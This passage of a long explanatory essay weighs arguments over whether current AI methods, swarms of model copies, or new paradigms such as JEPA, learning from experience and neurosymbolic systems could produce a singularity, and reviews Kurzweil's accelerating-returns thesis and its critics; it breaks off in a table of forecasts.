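Small errors in the yearly rates compound over a decade. If the three rates were 1.4, 2 and 2, effective compute would grow 5.6-fold a year and about 30-million-fold in a decade, about 1/300 of the original estimate. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty but consider tenfold yearly growth to be at the low end of published estimates. The calculation also counts better algorithms as an extension of existing methods, which is fair only if the gains came from refinements and not from new designs.

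Investment is the factor most likely to fall short, since spending can't grow 2.5 times a year forever. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* interprets OpenAI's case for continuing as a claim that costs rise exponentially but so does the value of the results, and the revenue funds the next round.

Even if investment stops growing, better hardware and better algorithms would together still give a 4.5-fold gain each year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious figure of four for how many times cheaper a fixed piece of AI work becomes each year, which makes it about a million times cheaper over ten years. A job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost around $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and a little under $1,000 after ten. Almost anyone could eventually commission work that is now costly. Genewein and colleagues' examples of such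 work include OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

Cheap copies of today's AI would change a great deal of office and laboratory work, but an intelligence explosion also requires the systems themselves to improve. If a developer could somehow put the full ten-billionfold increase into one training run, and the scaling formula held that far, the loss would fall to just under a third of its present value. With the millionfold increase, it would fall to half its present value. How much these reductions would matter depends on what kinds of errors remain.

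Some well-placed people have thought existing methods are enough. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counted the orders of magnitude of growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years, to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 could plausibly produce models that do the work of an AI researcher.

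Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)", and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He listed no new invention among the requirements. A month later he predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that such AI could be as little as one to two years away, though perhaps much further. The following month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that the amount of computation, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that scales matter far more than clever techniques.

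Amodei knows more than outsiders do about how his company's models are improving, but he also has to raise tens of billions of dollars. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord quotes both of Amodei's 2025 forecasts but draws a different conclusion from the spread of expert opinion. His own median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of three to 100 years.

### A superintelligence made of copies

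Existing methods may produce a system about as capable as one person and then get no further. Many supporters think that would still be enough for a singularity, because a company can copy software. A human expert takes decades to train and cannot be duplicated, whereas a digital system can be copied to a million machines in an afternoon with its memories intact. The copies can share what they learn, and faster chips would let them all think faster.

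Aschenbrenner expected companies to have enough chips to run many millions of copies of the first AGI soon after it was built. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he suggests perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at ten or more times human speed, compared with the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory. In the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI is about to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and that this could soon mean billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything.

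Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it reliably outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and took perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work over that decade. A million copies of a human-level AI running at ten times human speed would put in the same amount in about a week. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that a collective on this scale would be a superintelligence, even if no member exceeded human ability.

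But the work takes a week only if it can be divided perfectly among the copies. If some part of it would take one person ten years, with each step depending on the last, a copy running at ten times human speed needs a year for that part, and the other 999,999 copies can't speed it up.

The copies would also have to work well together. A contributor to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, expects them to do this better than people because they share the same weights, understand one another's writing and can all receive the same further training. Another participant replied that training a model for one task often makes it slightly worse at others, so nobody could merge a million specialists into one model that keeps all their skills. A network scientist's blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*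 (2026), complains that people who cite the wisdom of human groups tend to forget that groups can also become stupid together. Identical copies seem especially prone to this because they are likely to share blind spots.

### Naam's objection to swarms

Large teams of AI agents came into use in 2026, when OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is generally optimistic about technology, but in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) he concludes that adding agents mostly just solves many problems sooner. On harder problems, the gain from adding agents shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He calls these some of the steepest diminishing returns he has found anywhere in AI. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make one breakthrough after another on the hardest questions.

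In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Part of his case is that OpenAI's use of AI per researcher, measured in tokens, had grown 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 largely support his view. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty in two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. Even the Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence for swarms than it looks. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, credited mainly the underlying model and said the swarm deserved less than 10 per cent of the credit. He added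 that a thousand agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not checked because the experiment would cost too much.

However, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams of agents scored higher on certain tests than single agents with ample time and resources, and that only a team finished one of the tasks. If that result generalises, teams can do things their members can't do alone, but the evidence so far is limited to a few examples.

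Economists model the effect of crowding by assuming that N workers progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if the workers never get in one another's way and smaller if they do. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of copies of one OpenAI model. At those values, a million copies would work between 1,000 and 16,000 times as fast as one copy.

Crowding doesn't defeat the argument from numbers, because the 20,000 experts would get in one another's way too. Economists' estimates of λ for human teams fall in about the same range. If both groups have the same λ, the million copies, which outnumber the experts fifty to one and think ten times as fast, would finish the experts' decade of work in three and a half to seven and a half weeks, rather than the one week originally estimated.

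This reply works only if each copy is as good as a human expert, and Naam's evidence comes from models that are not yet that good in every field. His doubts are therefore stronger against the idea that enough copies of today's models would amount to a superintelligence than against the same idea about a million copies of a true AGI. Human civilisation shows that many human-level minds can together produce breakthroughs that none of them could produce alone, although people differ from one another far more than copies would.

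Supporters also answer that speed can lead to greater ability. Running AI experiments does not make a swarm more intelligent, but it may make the next model more intelligent. Brown doubts this will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but does not rule out three times faster. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, wonders how much the question matters while the underlying models keep improving so quickly with or without swarms.

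How much speed helps depends on how much of the research can be done in parallel. Anthropic finds simple swarms of agents most useful today for problems that split into independent parts, such as when each agent looks for security flaws in a different piece of software. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes standard growth models for assuming that society can use any amount of research effort at the same time. It treats the ability to divide up research as a kind of technology, which may improve more slowly than the supply of AI researchers grows.

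AI agents have recently become better at working together. Brown describes earlier reasoning models as loners that lost concentration when other agents sent them messages, and OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design AI teams much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, on his blog One Useful Thing, he admits he was wrong, because models have learned to organise the work themselves. He regards this as another case of Sutton's lesson. Another Epoch AI article, *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, predicts that developers will do more of this training, because the longer a task is, the more they gain by dividing it.

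Naam accepts that the returns may change and that he has less experimental data than he would like. He thinks a harder question is whether any number of agents could come up with the new concepts that self-improving AI might need.

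## The view that AI needs new methods first

Several of the best-known AI researchers doubt that today's methods can lead to a singularity, no matter how many copies of a model a company runs. They think current AI lacks something that lets people learn and reason as well as they do, and that somebody will have to invent it or a substitute.

Some critics of existing methods say they can't produce AGI at all, and others say only that better methods exist. Roitblat (2025) makes the first claim in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He argues that chatbots and similar models carry an "anthropogenic debt" because people state the problems in a well-structured form, design the networks and supply the training data, which leaves the models only simple calculations to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was closer to the second claim when he called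 the vast investments in scaling misplaced (TechSpot, *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*). Only the first claim rules out a singularity from existing methods, because a worse method could still produce AGI, and may do so first if companies spend enough on it.

Most arguments for the first claim start from something the human mind does and current models don't. They also depend on the premise that nothing else can do the same job. Cars travel without legs but can't climb stairs, so the premise has to be checked for each ability separately.

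### How many researchers agree

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67 per cent of them from people in universities and 19 per cent from corporate researchers. About a fifth of the respondents were students.

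News reports applied the 76 per cent figure to all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the questions on AGI drew similar numbers, the figure means 76 per cent of roughly 150 to 260 people.

The wording also doesn't define "current approach". AAAI published the results in March 2025, when commercial models trained to reason by reinforcement learning were only months old, so some respondents may not have counted that training as a current approach. Someone who doubts that scaling alone is enough may also still think scaling plus steady refinement is enough.

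In February 2026 Sam Altman told students at a Stanford hackathon that he would bet there was another architecture to find. He expected it to improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, earlier networks that process text one word at a time. In March, Marcus quoted the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* as a sign that insiders were losing faith in scaling. He contrasted it with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

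Altman was answering a question about which underrated area of research might suddenly take off. He seems to believe that a better architecture exists, but he did not say that AGI depended on it. In the same talk, he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

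Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* supports Altman's bet with proofs that some of the transformer's weaknesses are mathematical. One proof shows that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation holds, the work required by the transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the input's length. That is a good reason to look for a replacement, but it doesn't put any particular ability out of reach.

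### Predicting the world instead of words

Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and has since launched a company, AMI Labs, to pursue an alternative to large language models (LLMs). Before he left, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He thinks learning to predict words does not give a system a usable model of the world. Sarma and colleagues summarise his position as the view that systems that produce text one token at a time can never reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a world model, sensory input and the ability to plan.

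LeCun wants machines to learn a model they can plan with, and to learn it largely by watching. Much of what happens in a video is unpredictable, so the obvious method, training a network to predict the next frame pixel by pixel, would waste much of the network's capacity on details like where each leaf of a windblown tree will be a second later. Uncertainty is easier to handle in text, because a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. There are far too many possible frames to do the same for video.

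JEPA, LeCun's design, predicts a summary of the missing data instead. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a version on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun was one of the team, which worked mostly at Meta. The training has four steps:

1. The developers cut a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hide some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are their representations.
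3. A second network, the predictor, takes these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct representations. Training then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the error smaller.

In symbols, training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

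Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks the positions of the missing blocks. E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the slow copy. The bars stand for the sum of the differences between the two lists of numbers, ignoring their signs.

The encoder can make prediction easier by omitting the leaves from its representation of the tree. But if it omitted so much that every block got the same numbers, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing, a failure called representation collapse. V-JEPA 2 guards against this with the slow copy, whose weights cannot be adjusted directly by training because they are a running average of the encoder's weights. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) explains that other versions add a term to the training objective that favors representations containing more information.

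A system trained this way has learned only by watching. To add knowledge of actions, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arms' movements. The predictor forecasts the representation of the next frame after a given movement. To carry out a task, the robot starts with a picture of the desired result. It uses the predictor to forecast the results of different sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose forecast is closest to the picture, makes the first move and plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed unfamiliar objects this way, although the training data included nothing from either laboratory and nobody had trained the system on the task.

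That is an impressive result from so little robot data, but people had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals, and picking things up is much simpler than running a research programme. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that searching through possible movements also takes a lot of computation while the robot is working. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions another drawback: JEPA's forecasts are lists of numbers that people can't read, and other software can use them only if it has learned to. AMI Labs hopes to build world models that also simulate cause and effect in the abstract, so that an agent could plan how to enter a new market as well as how to move a cup. According to Transformer, planning with such models has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks.

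V-JEPA 2 also shows that LeCun disagrees more about what to scale than about whether to scale. Assran and colleagues raised its average score on six recognition tests by four points, to 88.2 per cent, by using more videos, a larger network, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips. They also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combined system beat others of its size on several video question-answering tests. LeCun, however, wants JEPA to replace language models.

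A network can learn a world model by predicting sequences. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the same type as a language model, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never saw a board, yet the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network's next moves fitted the altered board. It had learned to track the board because that helped it predict moves. Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, so this is weak evidence that predicting words produces a model of places like kitchens and forests.

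The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's report agrees with LeCun that an agent can't learn how to act just by reading or watching video. It adds that a body is enough for learning cause and effect but "not strictly necessary". An intelligence explosion also might not need physical common sense at first. Chalmers's argument requires only an AI that is good at building better AI, and most of that work is reading, writing code and running experiments on computers. Physical understanding would matter more once AI had to run laboratories and factories.

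LeCun's point about planning applies to computer work too, because research consists of long tasks with many steps. Transformer reports that leading language models are getting better at such tasks but often can't be relied on. The models are improving without the mechanism LeCun thinks this ability requires, so their performance is poor evidence that the mechanism is necessary.

### Learning from experience

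Rich Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" supporters of scaling often quote, thinks language models are the wrong thing to scale. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to mimic people by predicting what a person would say next, not what will happen next. He argued that they then get no feedback from the world on whether they were right.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton set out an alternative in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The agents they propose would learn continuously, over months or years, from their own actions and the results. Rewards would come from the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

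"Welcome to the Era of Experience," a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that AI can get only so far by imitating people. A model that had learned to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained the world in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. To improve on those explanations, it would have had to test its ideas. The paper cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as an example of what experience can add. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step.

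AlphaProof is good evidence for learning from experience but not for abandoning human data, since it began with a pretrained language model and human proofs. Today's leading models are trained with a similar mix of imitation and reward. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that imitation does not firmly limit what a system can achieve if it also learns from reward.

Sutton and Silver's argument is stronger where nobody can check an answer quickly. A researcher may need two years to find out whether a line of work was worth starting, and existing methods give a model little practice at such choices. But an agent that learned entirely from experience would also have to wait two years for the reward, without human experience to draw on in the meantime. Roitblat's objection that AI depends on human intelligence is also hard to answer here, since people still choose most of the problems and write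 most of the checks.

### Learning more from less

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists many arguments of this kind and acknowledges that some may be special cases of others. That seems true of the arguments from Ilya Sutskever, François Chollet and Steven Byrnes, who all start from the fact that people learn a lot from little experience.

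A writer in Transformer practised driving for 50 hours before getting a licence, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation.

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first, only more so. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He has said that scaling will keep bringing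 improvements but that something important will still be missing. He has not explained publicly what he plans to build.

Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, builds this idea into the definition of intelligence. He has long held that scaling up deep learning cannot by itself produce general intelligence, as BBVA OpenMind reports. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a high score at a task shows little about a system's intelligence, because its makers can buy the score with enough training data or built-in knowledge. What counts is how efficiently the system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his measure is the average, over the tasks that a system masters, of

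G / (P + E)

G is how far the task goes beyond what the system has encountered before, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is its experience. Suppose Sutskever's two students master the same task, and each began with knowledge worth 100 hours of practice. The denominator, P + E, is then 10,100 for the first student and 200 for the second, so the second comes out about fifty times as intelligent. Chollet wants to build systems that search for short programs to solve each new problem, with neural networks guiding the search.

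A definition of intelligence doesn't determine what an inefficient learner can do. Both students can program, and a singularity depends on whether AI can do research. Software can also make up for slow learning because it can be copied. Waymo can put everything its system learns into every car in its fleet, whereas one person's 50 hours of driving practice teach nobody else to drive. If AI needs 100 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, but the developer can then copy that skill a million times, the practice per copy is far less than a person needs.

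This works only when there is plenty to practise on. A scientist who opens up a new field may have only a dozen experimental results to think about, and no company can supply a million more. Language models do learn some tasks efficiently, from a few examples in their input, though they acquired this ability through inefficient training. Believers and sceptics probably disagree most here about how far the ability extends, which is a question for experiments more than for definitions.

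The same gap leads Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, to expect that researchers will eventually find a learning algorithm like the brain's, which would need far less computation than people assume. He thinks that the human cortex and some connected regions run a powerful general learning algorithm that starts each life with very little knowledge, while older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus, supply the drives that steer it. As evidence, he cites the fact that people with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors invented farming, writing and quantum mechanics with nobody to copy. Language models get their abilities by imitating those people, so Byrnes doubts that they could do the same. He studies how to make a brain-like system safe and is not trying to build one.

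Human history shows that a better learning algorithm than today's is possible. It is less clear that AI needs one, because AI can start from what people have already written and build on it. Byrnes would reply that models can't keep building on it for long, because they can extend an existing field but can't found a new one. Proving a theorem that mathematicians had already stated doesn't count against his claim, since people supplied the field and the question.

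### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks can't reliably learn general rules. In an early experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it got the last digit wrong. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the input, and could apply it to any number. Marcus argues that people can think with variables, so they can represent "the output is x" for any input x, whereas the network had learned only what usually happened to each digit.

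He therefore wants hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", systems, in which neural networks would handle perception and guesswork and explicit symbols would handle rules and logic. Many researchers have some sympathy with this view. In the reasoning section of AAAI's survey, 61.8 per cent of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

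A developer can supply symbols without redesigning the network. A language model that has to copy a number exactly can write and run a one-line program that stores the number in a variable. Checking a proof by computer is also symbolic reasoning. Marcus counts such systems as a vindication, and he has a point, because he said that networks needed help from symbols and developers gave them symbolic tools. But developers kept the pretrained language model at the centre, so the result is an improvement to the existing design. Marcus may have been right about the missing mechanism, but that does not mean AI needs a new paradigm.

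He could still object that borrowed tools are not enough, because the network determines when to use them and what to write. The computer scientist Zeki Doruk Erden similarly complains that neurosymbolic research in general leaves the underlying network a black box, without the precision and clarity of symbols.

### Learning without forgetting

Erden (2025) writes in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that there is "no mechanistic path" from present AI to the recursive improvement that a singularity requires. His main reason is that today's networks can't learn new things without destroying what they have already learned.

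Erden sees a singularity as the continuation of a much older acceleration in evolution and technology, which have both sped up because each reuses what it has already made as parts for something more complex. He argues that an AI would have to go through a cycle to take part. It would build a model of its environment and use the model to act more effectively. It might also change the environment to suit its purposes, as people do when they make tools. Better actions and tools would let it gather knowledge that it couldn't reach before, and the new knowledge would improve the model. The cycle breaks at this last step if adding knowledge damages what the model already contains.

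Erden attributes the damage to how networks learn. Training looks for a single function that fits all the data at once. When a developer later trains the network on a new task, training looks for a function that fits the new data, and nothing in the process protects the old abilities. Erden calls this "destructive adaptation" rather than the usual "catastrophic forgetting" because the new training overwrites the old abilities, whereas "forgetting" suggests that they fade from disuse. The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them together, so a lack of capacity isn't the cause.

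Developers can mix old examples into the new training, a method called replay. Erden considers this a workaround that becomes impractical as past examples accumulate. Other fixes rely on experience being divided into separate tasks, which it rarely is outside a laboratory. A language model can adapt to material in its input, but Erden doesn't count this as learning because it leaves no permanent change in the model.

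His second complaint is that nobody can take a trained network apart. Its knowledge is spread across many connections, so engineers can't easily reuse one piece of it or combine it with the planning methods computer scientists have developed over decades. He attributes both problems to a lack of internal structure and looks to biology for a remedy.

Twentieth-century evolutionary theory explained how genes spread through populations but not how organisms develop. Later work showed that much of evolution consists of changing when and where existing genes are active. In one experiment, biologists activated a fruit fly gene called *Eyeless* in the tissue that forms the wings, and the fly's existing genetic instructions produced eye-like structures there.

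Erden wants AI to grow in a similar way. A system would seal off skills that work, so that later learning couldn't damage them, and a higher level of control would combine them for new purposes. The system would add capacity only when a new task required it. He thinks this requires building blocks more capable than artificial neurons, which would make it a new paradigm by almost any definition. He cites a few early systems with promising results.

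Erden is right that networks overwrite old knowledge, but his conclusion assumes that a single agent improves itself and must carry its knowledge forward in its own weights. In Good's version of the argument, each machine builds a successor. A developer can train the successor from scratch on the old data and everything its predecessor discovered, so the predecessor does not need to retain what it learned.

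People have always had to pass on knowledge in this way, because every expert dies and each new one has to start by learning to read. Erden considers this a weakness that AI could avoid. It surely slows science down, but it didn't prevent the Industrial Revolution.

He also says that no model can learn from data missing from its training set, and that this keeps AI from expanding knowledge. But a model with fixed weights can still reason its way to a new result, write it down and use it in the next step, or run an experiment and read the outcome. The Navier–Stokes proof was not in any model's training data. For a project lasting days or weeks, notes and a long input may provide much of what permanent learning would, though they are probably a poorer substitute for the tacit skill that a researcher builds over years.

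The strength of his objection to replay depends partly on how often a developer retrains. Suppose a system gathers one unit of new data every month, and the developer retrains it each month on everything gathered so far. Over a year the training covers 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 units, compared with 12 if the system could learn each unit once and keep it. That is 6.5 times the work. With nightly retraining on each day's data, the ratio rises to 183. If every round also repeats the original pretraining, the total work is much greater. Replay is therefore a poor way to help a household robot remember the previous day, but it is practical for a company that releases a new model every few months.

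So there is a mechanistic path, in which new models learn from the written results of earlier ones. It is slower than the path Erden imagines, in which breakthroughs solve major human problems within days or weeks. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months, and without continual learning, what one generation of AI learned in its work could reach the next generation's weights only as fast as developers could train the new models.

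## The view that new technologies will arrive on schedule

Even if AI needs a method that nobody has invented yet, a singularity may not be far away. Inventors have often replaced one technology with another as the old one approached its limits. Some forecasters think this happens regularly enough that we can extend the overall trend without knowing what the next invention will be.

### Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves

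Kurzweil calls this regularity the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, then computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but computing power per dollar rose through all five paradigms. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

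According to Kurzweil, each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, he gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers kept shrinking the tubes until any smaller tube would lose its vacuum, then switched to transistors, which work differently. He argues that people look harder for the next paradigm as the limits of the current one become clear. A new S-curve therefore starts as the old one flattens, and together the curves form an exponential.

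Suppose each paradigm makes computers a thousand times better over 20 years and then stops improving. Four paradigms with no gaps between them would give a trillionfold improvement in 80 years, which is a doubling about every two years. If one of them arrived 20 years late, the same improvement would take 100 years, and the average doubling time would rise only to two and a half years. But computers would not improve at all during the delay, so a trend that holds up well over a century can still be a poor guide to the next ten years.

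Kurzweil thinks that existing technologies are not enough, but he doesn't expect the need for new ones to delay the singularity. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over, with optical, DNA and quantum computing among the other candidates. Showing that a current technology will reach a limit is not an objection to his view, because he already expects such limits.

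He supports the charts with a small model, in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Knowledge leads to better computers, which help engineers add to their knowledge, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = C₂NV, and the growth rate itself rises. Neither version has a term for paradigms, limits or inventions. The model shows what happens if new technologies always arrive in time, so it isn't evidence that they will.

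### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 (Allen and Greaves, 2011). They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but disagreed with Kurzweil's prediction that it would happen by 2045. They thought it would require much smarter software as well as faster computers, and that nobody could write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

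Allen and Greaves saw no sign that this understanding was growing exponentially. They described a complexity brake, in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they go into a natural system. Science gets past such difficulties through occasional insights, and "truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* identifies three possible routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's argument: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long. AI Impacts replies that they measured neither how much progress was still needed nor how fast researchers were making it. Without both measurements, we can't tell whether "slow" progress would produce the software before or after 2045.

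Kurzweil (2011) replied about a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read his book and had cited only his 2001 essay. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), quotes the main exchanges. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like Kurzweil's "will work until they don't". Kurzweil said they were confusing one paradigm with the trend that spans many. He gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers eventually could not shrink any further. By then, he said, researchers were under pressure to find something else.

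Kurzweil also compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely without being able to predict the path of any one molecule. He thinks the overall progress of technology is predictable in the same way, even though single projects are not.

The comparison works better for progress within a paradigm than for changes of paradigm. A thimbleful of air contains more than 10^19 molecules, so their differences average out. The differences among thousands of engineering projects might average out too, which would help explain why Moore's law was so steady. But computing's five paradigms have had only four changes between them. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the average of four waiting times still varies half as much as a single one.

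Kurzweil argued that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen and Greaves feared, because its design has to fit in the genome. He put that design at tens of millions of bytes, far too few to specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. This limits how much there is to discover, but it is weak evidence of how long the discovery will take, because something short can still be very hard to find, as some proofs are.

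Vinge raised a similar concern about software in a 2005 talk. He presented hardware progress much as Kurzweil does, as a curve lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. He then considered the possibility that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. In that case, each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do, and exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in programs. Vinge still thought a singularity was the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe.

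### Objections to the curve-fitting

Some of Kurzweil's most important charts show milestones from the big bang to the internet arriving at ever shorter intervals. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected the data for them, and in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he warns that some of it was weak. One of his 14 lists of milestones consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he added them himself. Kurzweil counted the average of 13 of the lists as one more list and said he had 15 independent sources.

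Modis also objects to how Kurzweil judged whether an exponential fitted his data. Kurzweil reported the correlation between the curve and the data, but a steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated even though one would describe the other very badly.

His main objection is that nothing grows exponentially forever. Natural growth follows the logistic function, the standard S-curve:

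X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is when growth reaches half of it, and α sets how steep the curve is. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis calculates that the two differ by only 15 per cent when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. He denies that a cascade of S-curves can avoid levelling off, because the small curves usually fit inside a larger one that also levels off. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and none are left to find.

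Modis concludes that once an exponential trend has begun to seriously affect society, it can grow at most about 14-fold more. His equation doesn't support such a low limit. If a trend still looks exponential, it is probably below 13 per cent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least seven times higher and could be a million times higher. He gets an upper limit only by adding a rule of thumb that nothing can have a serious impact before it reaches a tenth of its final size. Computers are a clear counterexample, since they had transformed banking and accounting by the 1980s with a tiny fraction of today's power.

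In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil says he had already acknowledged that individual paradigms level off. He thinks physics leaves room for computing power per dollar to improve by another factor of trillions. He adds that software also improves quickly. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, because processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times more efficient. This is a good answer to people who think software is stuck, but the researchers were speeding up a task they already knew how to do. Allen and Greaves were worried about tasks that nobody knew how to program.

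The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubts that progress has accelerated. In *Singular Simplicity*, he compares his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the development of computers. Such lists depend on who writes them. One reader of the article, who expected to agree with Nordmann, began listing changes since 1957 and thought of so many that he changed his mind.

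Nordmann's stronger point is that people wrongly apply the growth rate of computer chips to other fields. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated that the interfaces would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann thought they were ignoring the exhausting concentration each bit required, and that removing this limit would take much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain processes.

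### How the forecasts have fared

Enough time has passed to check several of these claims.

| Forecast | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001: supercomputers match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010 | About three years late |
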